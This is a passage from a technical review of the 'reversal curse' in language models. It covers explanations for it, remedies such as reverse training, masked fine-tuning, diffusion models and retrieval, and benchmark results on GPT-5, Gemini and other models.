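However, only "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked in this model, while the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The two statements are interchangeable in the one-layer theory, where "Alice's husband" is the sum of two vectors, but evidently not in a real language model. The success at 50 per cent is therefore weaker support for the theory than it appears.

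The reworded statement may also give away part of the answer, because it trains the model to produce "Alice" after "The wife of … is", which is nearly the test question. The model then only has to put "Bob" in place of "Alice's husband", and the other two kinds of question prepare it for that by training it to answer "Bob" to both. Strictly speaking, the statement contains no reversed fact. No training text puts Bob's name before Alice's, and the statement would be just as true if Alice had married Dan. But whoever writes it must know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". This experiment included such a statement for every wife who was the answer to a test question. A stricter one would include them for half the couples and test the other half.

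The wording also let the model learn a shortcut, which was to copy whichever name appeared in the question. Within a few training steps, it answered almost every test question with the husband's name. The share of these answers fell to about 10 per cent in the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again, reaching around 60 per cent with the plain identity statements. The two-couple grid also produces "Bob's wife is Bob" when it has no vector for "wife".

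Accuracy fell as names got longer, from close to 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50 per cent for two-token names such as Sophia and 10 per cent for three-token names such as Catalina. Most full names are longer than three tokens. Accuracy also varied from 12 to 55 per cent depending on *weight decay*, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The main experiments used the setting with the highest test score, so 50 per cent is close to the best this set-up achieved.

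### Do models know what "inverse" means?

A model might fail on "Who is Bob's wife?" because it never learned that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of order by training small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text stated only one side of each relation, such as "A is the father of B".

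The researchers could then ask the models "Who is the son of A?". The text had said only that A is the father of B, so this question uses a different relation word but keeps the order from A to B. Under suitable training conditions, the models answered over 95 per cent of such questions correctly. Accuracy was far lower on questions such as "Who is the father of B?", which use the word from the text but go from B to A. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, where there is no second word to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders.

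This is good evidence that the model fails because of the order of the names, not because it hasn't learned the relation. It also agrees with the first two-couple grid, in which the model had learned that the answer was a wife but not which one. The experiment used a few sentence templates and a narrow set of relations, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not test for the gap in models already trained on ordinary text.

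Kim and colleagues show that next-token training alone can sometimes teach a model to infer facts missing from its training data. They trained models with about 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training data included every relation for half of the families but omitted all "father" and "mother" facts for the other half. The models had to infer the missing facts from those that remained, such as who was whose son. With little weight decay, all the models failed. With more, some failed and others scored nearly 100 per cent, though all of them had learned the training facts perfectly.

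Kim and colleagues found a structure in the successful models that the failed ones lacked. They could use the successful models' internal activity to estimate a matrix for each relation that scored whether two people had that relation. Swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix gave a working matrix for "wife". In these models, a single record could serve both directions, and an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse.

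However, the setup made the missing facts easier to infer. Members of a family shared a family name, so the name in the question narrowed the answer to ten people. The missing facts also followed from several others, since the father is both the mother's husband and the son's parent. An isolated fact, such as who composed a little-known piece, has no such support.

### Reversal as a binding problem

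In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun propose that the cause lies in how models represent people and things. In cognitive science, the *binding problem* is the question of how a mind joins separate pieces of information into a single object. Wang and Sun propose that transformers do this poorly in two ways. First, their representations of a concept are inconsistent, so a model represents Bob differently when it reads his name than when it must produce it. Second, their representations are entangled, so learning about one concept disturbs others.

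Their experiments supported both conjectures and led them to a different design based on a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA model learns to predict an internal representation of the missing part of its input instead of the exact words. This makes it easier for the model to use the same representation of Bob in both questions and answers. The new model learned to reverse facts without specially rearranged training data and without seeing the words to the right. Adding memory layers that kept concepts separate improved it further. It could then solve large arithmetic reasoning problems by combining facts stored in its weights, and it did better than leading language models that were given the facts in the prompt and wrote out long chains of thought.

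The result suggests that the failure comes from one-directional text together with the way standard transformers represent names, because changing the design in this way should not have helped if the order of the text were enough to cause the failure. Ma and colleagues' finding about name length, which they note Wang and Sun also observed, fits this explanation, since a model has to assemble a three-token name from its parts but not a one-token name. However, Nanda's account predicts the same difference, because recognising and producing a name differ more when the name has several tokens, so the finding doesn't favour either explanation.

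### Which explanations conflict?

Several of these explanations describe the same failure at different levels. The training rule gives the model no direct signal for the reverse fact, the look-up table explanation describes where the missing entry would be, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the entry stays empty in a simple model. Ma and colleagues agree with all of this for a model that trains only on direct facts.

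The sources disagree about whether the failure is inevitable. Nanda could not see a reasonable way for a transformer to treat the two directions symmetrically. The one-layer model with an identity bridge and the successful family models are examples of how it can happen, but they don't show that it happens in ordinary training, where facts are less regular and nobody adds identity statements. The separate entries that *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found need not contradict the shared matrices in the family models. The models and training differed, and a test for a constant step from a fact to its reverse could miss a structure in which rows and columns are swapped.

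The binding and nuclear-norm accounts overlap more than they conflict. In Ma and colleagues' theory, each name has the same vector as a question and as an answer, so the inconsistency that Wang and Sun describe does not arise. The model still fails when it trains only on direct facts, so inconsistent representations cannot be the whole cause. But it succeeds when it also trains on identity statements, which teach it to link each name it reads to the same name as an answer. This link is close to what Wang and Sun think transformers lack. The weakest explanation is that models don't understand inverse relations, because the models trained on invented families plainly did.

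## What removes the failure?

A language model can learn to answer reverse questions if its training makes it produce the missing answer. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids the failure without any training, if a search finds the right text. The identity bridge tested by Ma and colleagues also helped, as did Wang and Sun's JEPA model, but both are still experimental.

### Training on reversed text

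Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once as written and once backwards. One of their examples is a sentence about Tom Cruise, shown here without the date:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Every word reversed | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
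| Names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |

The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed versions the mother's name comes first and the model has to predict "Cruise" later. Golovneva and colleagues compare reversed English to a second language. The method works only if the model can use what it learns from reversed text when it answers in ordinary English.

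A test with invented names made of code words shows why names should stay whole. Models given ordinary training scored zero on the reverse questions. Reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8 per cent for two-word names but 2.0 per cent for five-word names, while reversing the text but keeping names whole gave 100 per cent at every length. Finding the names takes an extra program, so the researchers also tried cutting each text into random pieces and reversing their order. This worked equally well if the pieces could be as long as the names.

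They then fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on Berglund and colleagues' data about invented people. When the text put the name first, accuracy at naming the person from the description rose from zero to 89.7 per cent with whole names and 99.0 per cent with random pieces. When the text put the description first and the question asked for the description, accuracy reached only 6.0 per cent with whole names, probably because that method still scrambles the words of a description, and 70.0 per cent with random pieces.

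Reverse training also works poorly when a question gives only one clue. Golovneva and colleagues trained models from scratch on biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. When the reversal kept names whole, the models named 99.0 per cent of people from all six attributes and 87.8 per cent from three, but none from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, and the researchers think the model links it to them as a group rather than to each one separately.

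### What reverse training costs

Training on all the text twice takes twice as much computing. To measure whether this is worthwhile, Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text and compared reverse training with two baselines. The *data-matched* model trained on the same text, but only forwards, so it used half the computing. The *compute-matched* model used as much computing as reverse training, but trained on twice as much text, all forwards. Each model had to name a celebrity, given the name of one of the celebrity's parents.

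| Training | Different tokens | Tokens processed | Correct on first try | Correct within ten tries | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-matched | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.8% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Compute-matched | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Reversed, some names whole | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 3.6% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Reversed in random pieces | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.6% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

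(Finding names is slow, so the third model kept them whole in only 5 per cent of the reversed text.)

For a developer that has run out of good text, the relevant comparison is the data-matched one, where reverse training improved both the reverse answers and the benchmark average. Part of that improvement may come from the extra computing, since neither baseline was trained on the same text forwards twice. For a developer with plenty of text but a fixed computing budget, the compute-matched comparison is more relevant. There, reverse training still improved the reverse answers but lowered the benchmark average by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Scores on the celebrity questions are low throughout because the models were small and had no fine-tuning.

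### Rewriting facts in another order

Reversed statements in normal English avoid the need for a second language, but someone has to write them. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, measured how much the order matters, using 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 that their models had not seen. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the articles, with or without ten paraphrases of each. Their score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply:

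| Fine-tuning text | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| With paraphrases in the same order | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| With paraphrases in a changed order | 72.1% | 62.8% |

Same-order paraphrases nearly doubled the direct score but added only 11 points to the reverse score. Paraphrases that changed the order closed most of the gap. Reverse scores fell to zero for invented people but never did here, probably because real articles mention some facts in both orders.

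In the same experiments, reverse training with names kept whole did much worse than Golovneva and colleagues had found. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.5 per cent on reverse questions about name-first facts and 1.1 per cent on those about biographies. The two teams used different models and training texts, so how well the method works may depend on such details.

A language model can also do the rewriting. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) asked a model to list what follows from each training sentence. For example, given that trillips are taller than zax, it should add that zax are shorter than trillips. They also gave the model the whole dataset and asked it to draw conclusions linking one document to the others. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning text raised accuracy on reverse questions about invented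 celebrities from near zero to nearly perfect. This requires generating a large amount of extra text before training, and the model can only benefit from inferences somebody thought to ask for.

### Learning to fill gaps

Another remedy changes what the model has to predict. A *masked language model* learns to fill in hidden words, such as the name in "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", using the words on both sides of each gap.

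Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared next-token prediction with blank filling by fine-tuning two GLM models, which can learn either way, on name-first facts about invented people. With next-token training, both models scored zero on the reverse questions. With blank filling, the smaller model scored 88 per cent and the larger one 74 per cent. The models and facts were the same, so the difference must come from the training method.

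*Diffusion language models* write a whole text by starting with a row of gaps and filling them over several steps, in any order. Researchers often test LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, and Dream, which has 7 billion.

### Why does it help when the gap moves?

In the training sentence about Hawthorne, the gap comes before the title. In a reverse question, the title comes first and the gap comes after it. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues point out that practice with one arrangement need not carry over to the other. They work out why it does in a model with one layer, where the support that a visible word B gives to a candidate answer A is

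support = α × Y[A, B]

Y[A, B] is the entry in A's row and B's column of a grid like the one for the two couples. The other factor, α, is the share of the model's attention that B gets when the model fills the gap. Most current models represent word positions in a way that affects only α, so Y[A, B] is the same whether B is to the left or the right of the gap. Each training step in which the model fills in A with B visible raises Y[A, B] and lowers the entries for other answers in B's column. The reverse question, which gives B and asks for A, uses the same entry. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y[B, A] instead.

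Answering the reverse question still requires a large enough α. For RoPE, the usual way of representing positions, Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about how the model's internal vectors vary. Under these assumptions, the average correlation is at least 0.337 when the word is within 50 tokens of the gap on either side.

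The researchers tested the theory on one-layer models trained only on sequences in which the answer came before the clue. With sequences of ten tokens, an ordinary model got no reverse questions right, and a masked diffusion model with RoPE got 43.1 per cent right. Accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent with a method that keeps the two attention scores perfectly correlated, and fell to 11.5 per cent with one that mixes the position into what the grid stores. These changes in accuracy are good evidence for the theory because the researchers altered only the part of the model that should matter if it is true.

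They also fine-tuned larger models on facts in one order only. The table gives their results for T-REx, a set of facts about many kinds of entity, and for a set of parents and children:

| Model | Type | T-REx, direct | T-REx, reverse | Parent and child, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
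| Qwen 2.5 7B | next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | next-token | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

(The last column is for text that put the parent first.)

Qwen 3.5 is a reasoning model, but the researchers limited replies to 32 tokens, which left it almost no room to reason. Dream's developers converted it from a next-token model, which may explain its weaker reverse score on T-REx.

The diffusion models did far better than the others, but they still had a reversal gap. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, looked into why. They trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and asked about each fact in four ways:

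| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

Order is only part of LLaDA's problem. The model did worse on "Whose child is A?" than on one of the reverse questions, even though "Whose child is A?" keeps the order of the training text and changes only the wording. He et al. also found that in 27 per cent of its errors, the model got only part of a name right. They tried hiding whole names instead of single tokens, adding some reversed statements, and training the model to fill in the inverse relation. In a comparison across question wordings, these changes raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" to only 49.8 per cent.

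Diffusion models also need more computing to train. By one estimate, they need up to 16 times as much as next-token models to predict unseen text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines that figure. Diffusion models need more computing partly because they have to learn to fill every possible pattern of gaps. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), some of these patterns are probably computationally very hard to fill, even in data that is easy to predict in the right order. Diffusion models compare better when text is scarce. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which diffusion models trained repeatedly on the same text kept improving after next-token models had stopped.

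### Masked fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues found a way to give an existing next-token model some of the same practice. Their *masked fine-tuning* prompts the model with a copy of the text that has gaps in it and trains the model to write out the complete text. If the copy omits Hawthorne's name but keeps the title of his work, the model has to produce the name after seeing the title. The method doesn't change the model's design, and varying the gaps produces many training examples from one document.

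The table shows reverse scores for Llama 3.1 8B without any paraphrases, with LLaDA for comparison:

| Facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, name first | 0.0% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Invented people, description first | 2.7% | 92.3% | 79.0% |
| Invented biographies | 0.2% | 59.8% | 69.6% |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | 28.2% | 93.0% | 77.8% |

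Masked fine-tuning also raised the direct score on the Wikipedia articles from 37.7 to 98.0 per cent, so an organisation might use it even if it did not care about reverse questions. Both figures are the best scores each model reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The main drawback is that each exercise contains the text twice, once with gaps and once complete.

### One stored fact or two?

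A model that answers in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four datasets to try to determine which. *Simple Reversal* consists of three-token facts about 1,000 made-up entities. *Nonsense Entities* has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". *Fictional Celebrity* uses the people invented by Berglund and colleagues, and *Semantic Structure* is a hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense names. The training text gave many facts in both orders, to show that the relations could be reversed, but gave the test facts in only one order.

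Next-token training scored close to zero on the reverse questions in all four datasets, and both kinds of gap filling did better. The researchers then repeated the training on three of them without ever hiding the entity that came first in the text, which is the answer to the reverse question:

| Dataset | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
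| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that seeing the words on both sides is not enough. The models in that column saw both entities and filled gaps, but they never had to produce the entity that the reverse question asks for. In a further test, the researchers hid everything except the second entity. The masked model then failed even the direct question, although the answer was visible in every training example.

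The difference between the two middle columns is weaker evidence about which method is better, because the models differed in size. On the two language datasets, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the fine-tuned model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The 45.0 per cent for masked fine-tuning is far below the 94.9 per cent that Pan and colleagues report for the same invented people. Pan and colleagues used other models, gave credit for partly correct answers and reported the score from the best point in training, so an organisation should test the method on its own model before relying on it.

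To check whether the models had learned only that two names go together, the researchers gave them the start of a false statement, such as "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had learned only the association would have continued with "femp". None did, so the models had learned the direction of the relation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the differences in the models' internal activity between pairs of facts, to see whether it could identify pairs in which one fact was the reverse of the other. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked models, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

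This fits the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which the training sentence and the reverse question share one entry, Y[A, B], and the direct question uses another, Y[B, A]. Gap filling trains both entries from one sentence because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. If this is right, gap filling gives the model the reverse fact as well, but doesn't teach it to work out reverse facts in general. A company that used masked fine-tuning on this year's documents should not expect it to repair facts that the model had previously learned in one direction.

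### Do leading models have such training?

Companies that build leading models have published some of this research. Golovneva and colleagues worked at Meta, and Google DeepMind researchers contributed to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. But a company may publish a method without using it in its products.

Google has also built at least two diffusion language models, Gemini Diffusion (cited in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, 2025) and DiffusionGemma (cited in *Sangam*, 2026). The company promoted DiffusionGemma for faster text generation, and neither model is evidence of how Google trains its main Gemini models. This research doesn't establish whether any leading assistant has had reverse or masked training. An auditor should ask the developer, and test the assistant in both directions whatever the answer.

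### Putting the fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues had already shown that models can reverse a single fact supplied in the prompt. For a fairer comparison with fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the same dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. For the invented celebrities, they compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probabilities it gave three wrong ones.

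The model was almost always right when the dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It did worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four names at random because it favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

The prompt's advantage was smaller in other datasets. It was still noticeable for comparisons between nonsense words, though the unfamiliar words may have made the prompt harder to use. In a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reverse questions, probably because the model could infer answers from related facts. For instance, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has a clue that eagles are birds, even if it has seen that relation only as "birds include eagles". The prompt still did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with added inferences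 often did better than the prompt.

For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the facts interfered with each other as the prompt got longer. They tested only one model and call for similar research on newer reasoning models.

An assistant with thousands of documents needs a way to choose which ones to read. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that retrieving relevant documents makes up for a model's failure to generalise from what it learned in training. They compare retrieval to human memory of particular events, which lets people use something they once noticed for a purpose they did not have at the time. A model's weights mostly store what helped with its training task, but a retrieved document still contains all its original information, including facts that were irrelevant to that task.

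The researchers trained small models from scratch on facts about 1,000 made-up entities. Without retrieval, the models scored close to zero on reverse questions, though they could recall the direct facts and reverse a fact given in the prompt. When the researchers added a relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the models answered the reverse questions very well. Irrelevant documents alone helped little.

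The models also needed some training documents that contained a fact and its reverse together. Without these, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 per cent. Current assistants have presumably been trained on many such documents, since even GPT-3 could reverse a fact supplied in its prompt. The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the relevant document themselves. In a real assistant, a search has to find it, and the researchers did not solve that problem.

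### Fine-tune the assistant or let it look things up?

Suppose a company's directory says "The manager of the Rotterdam warehouse is Ana Reis", and an employee asks the company's assistant which warehouse Reis manages. An assistant fine-tuned on the directory in the ordinary way may well be able to name the warehouse's manager and still fail this question. If the assistant instead searches the directory for "Ana Reis", it will find the same line as a search for "Rotterdam" would, and can read the answer there.

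Retrieval is therefore a better default than fine-tuning for facts. When a new manager takes over, the company can edit one line instead of retraining the model. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on paraphrased Wikipedia text stopped improving after about ten paraphrases and still did worse than retrieval. That research predates masked fine-tuning, which might narrow the difference.

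Fine-tuning is still useful for teaching an assistant a style or a task, and some assistants have to work without a search tool. A company that fine-tunes a model on facts should use masked fine-tuning or add statements of the facts in reverse order. It should then test the model with reverse questions about facts it did not add in reverse order.

Looking things up requires a search and a longer prompt for every question, and the search may miss the right page. This could happen if the employee writes "Anna Rice" or the directory lists Reis only by her staff number. The assistant may then fall back on its weights, where the fact may be missing or available in only one direction.

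## Do current models still fail reversed questions about real facts?

The newest models with published results still do somewhat worse on reversed questions about real facts, but the gap is far smaller than for invented facts. In the largest recent test, GPT-5 had a reversal gap of about 9 points when it answered immediately and about 2 points when it could reason first. GPT-4 did much worse in 2023, although the best-known test of it probably exaggerated the effect of reversing the questions.

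### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the child. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for instance, but not Cruise as her son. They asked each reverse question ten times and counted a success if any answer was right, yet GPT-4 succeeded for only 33 per cent of the pairs.

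Most of the parents are obscure, so it is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the direction of the question. Far more text mentions Tom Cruise than his mother. GPT-4 may have failed the reverse question because the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" was rare in its training data, in which case it would also have failed if asked where she was born. A fairer test would compare both directions for people who are about equally well known.

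The choice of pairs also favoured the direct question. A pair entered the test only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its direct accuracy on the 1,573 pairs is 100 per cent by construction. The test left out any pair for which GPT-4 could name the child but not the parent. The direct score of 79 per cent and the reverse score of 33 per cent therefore cover different sets of facts. Assuming two parents for each celebrity, GPT-4 was never asked the reverse question for about 430 of them. Its reverse score over all 2,000 parents would be 26 per cent if it failed on all of those and 47 per cent if it succeeded on all of them. Even at 47 per cent, the gap would be more than 30 points, so the selection can't explain all of it, though the obscure names might explain a good deal more.

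Berglund and colleagues also note that GPT-4 may sometimes have declined to answer because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about individuals. They therefore tested Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found that these too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

### The sentence before

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both problems when they asked GPT-4 for neighbouring sentences in *Pride and Prejudice*. They selected 2,873 pairs of consecutive sentences by length, not by whether GPT-4 could answer. Both sentences in a pair come from the same famous book, so neither is more obscure than the other. GPT-4 gave the next sentence about two-thirds of the time and the preceding one almost never, and it is hard to see what other than the order could explain the difference.

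However, this tests whether a model can recite a text, not whether it knows a fact. People write about most well-known facts in both orders, but they rarely quote novels backwards. People also have trouble recalling sequences backwards, so Allen-Zhu and Li included a task that people find easier, supplying the missing first character of a common four-character Chinese idiom. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would be right more than 80 per cent of the time, and they report that the task was very difficult for GPT-4.

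They also asked GPT-4 to name people given their birth date, birthplace and occupation. This is closer to what a user might ask, but it has the same selection problem as the celebrity test, because they included only the 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 had already given correctly.

### A test built from Wikipedia

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) created a more careful test of real facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Developers very probably train their models on Wikipedia, so the models will have seen each fact in at least the order its article uses. A direct question asks for whichever of two entities comes later in the article, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one.

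One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The article names Love and Money first. The ten questions about this fact are:

| Purpose | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Read the article up to the point where Paterson's name comes next, then continue it or answer a question about the bassist |
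| Direct | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again |
| Reverse | 2 | Name the band that Paterson formed with them |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer each of the direct and reverse questions with four options to choose from |

Each direct and reverse question comes in two wordings, one close to the article and one more conversational.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to find and discard those with more than one right answer. Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to make the answer unique. For example, several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model can therefore find the answer by recalling her films, without reversing the fact about the festival. Details like this probably make the measured gap smaller.

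### Encoding and knowing

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with and without thinking and without search. They asked each question eight times, and a grading model marked every answer. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The formula leaves out partly correct answers and abstentions. A model that gave three correct answers, one incorrect one and four of these others would get a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. It would also get a perfect grade for one correct answer and seven abstentions, but such replies were rare, at under 5 per cent of the total.

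A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It always does these tasks without thinking, and one success is enough to show that the fact is in the weights. The model *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions, because somebody who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded.

Under these definitions, every fact falls into one of five *knowledge profiles*. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three leading models of the time and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. Calderon and colleagues call the profile in the top row "direct recall", but it also requires correct answers to the reverse questions.

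| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known ("recall failure") | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known ("encoding failure") | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

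GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts, and GPT-5.2 encoded 92 per cent, so most of their failures were on facts they could supply when given the opening of the article. Size helped much more with encoding than with recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

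### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages to see whether models have more trouble with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. But of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without thinking and only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

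The leading models had stored most of the rare facts they got wrong in this benchmark, whereas researchers had usually assumed that models get such facts wrong because they never stored them. The result also strengthens the doubt about the celebrity test, since it shows that a model may fail to recall an obscure fact that is in its weights. But page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and even the least popular facts here are prominent enough for Wikipedia.

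### How large is the gap?

Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74.0 per cent. All but one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on reverse questions. The wording of the questions doesn't seem to be responsible, because Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any.

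The 9-point gap is small compared with the gap in the experiments with invented people, where reverse accuracy was close to zero. The main reason is probably that "direct" here refers to the order in one Wikipedia article. Other pages may well state the same fact the other way round, so a model could have learned both orders separately. WikiProfile measures how often models fail on reverse questions about real facts, but not whether they can infer a reverse fact that no text has stated.

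The 9-point reversal gap also understates how often the order changes the outcome for a particular fact. GPT-5 knew about 65 per cent of its encoded facts in both orders (61.6 out of 95.3). It must therefore have answered only the direct question for about 18 per cent and only the reverse question for about 9 per cent, and the gap is the difference between these two figures. GPT-5 failed in reverse on about 22 per cent of the facts it could give in the direct order. Some of those failures have nothing to do with order, since it also failed in the direct order on about 13 per cent of the facts it could give in reverse.

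### Does the encoding test create the gap?

Calderon and colleagues compare direct and reverse questions only on encoded facts, and both encoding tasks ask for the same entity as the direct question. In the example, the answer to all three is "Bobby Paterson". The comparison therefore keeps facts that the model has already given in the direct order, which is a milder form of the selection in the celebrity test.

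The selection can have only a small effect on GPT-5's result, since it leaves out only about 5 per cent of the facts. Even if GPT-5 knew all of those in reverse and none in the direct order, the gap over all facts would still be about 4 points. Calderon and colleagues also repeated the comparison on all the facts, encoded or not, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The same was true when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. The selection matters more for weak models. The smallest Gemma 3 encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so its results on encoded facts cover a small and unusual part of the benchmark.

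The order of the encoding test matters more for interpreting a failure. If a model can continue the article with Paterson's name, its weights link the band to the bassist, but they may not link the bassist to the band. When such a model can't name Paterson's band, Calderon and colleagues count a recall failure. But the experiments with invented facts suggest that training in one order may not store the reverse link, which would leave the model with nothing to recall.

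Calderon and colleagues argue against this, concluding from the multiple-choice questions that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to produce the answer unaided. When given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Lin and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can use direct facts to answer a reverse question when it is given a list of options. Here, it can check whether Paterson was the bassist of each band listed. A good score therefore can't show whether the model has a reverse entry.

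A user gets a wrong answer whether the model failed to recall a fact or never stored it in the order the question requires. The difference matters to a developer, because better training in how to use stored facts might fix a recall failure, while a missing fact has to be added by training on text that states it in that order.

### Why does thinking help with a one-step fact?

Thinking raised GPT-5's score by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models, and did so substantially in the leading ones. Thinking also helped more with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on them, compared with 11 on popular facts.

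It isn't obvious why thinking before answering should help. A question such as where the band Oasis played its first gig has no steps to write down, as long division does. For models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues rule out the explanation that thinking only makes answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. Those models also became more consistent, giving the correct answer in more of the eight tries. Consistency got worse in most of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and thought only because the prompt told them to.

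Thinking seems mostly to help a model recall a fact it has already encoded, rather than work the answer out from other facts. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it, but less than 20 per cent of the facts that they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that lacks one fact about Oasis may also lack the others it would need to infer the answer.

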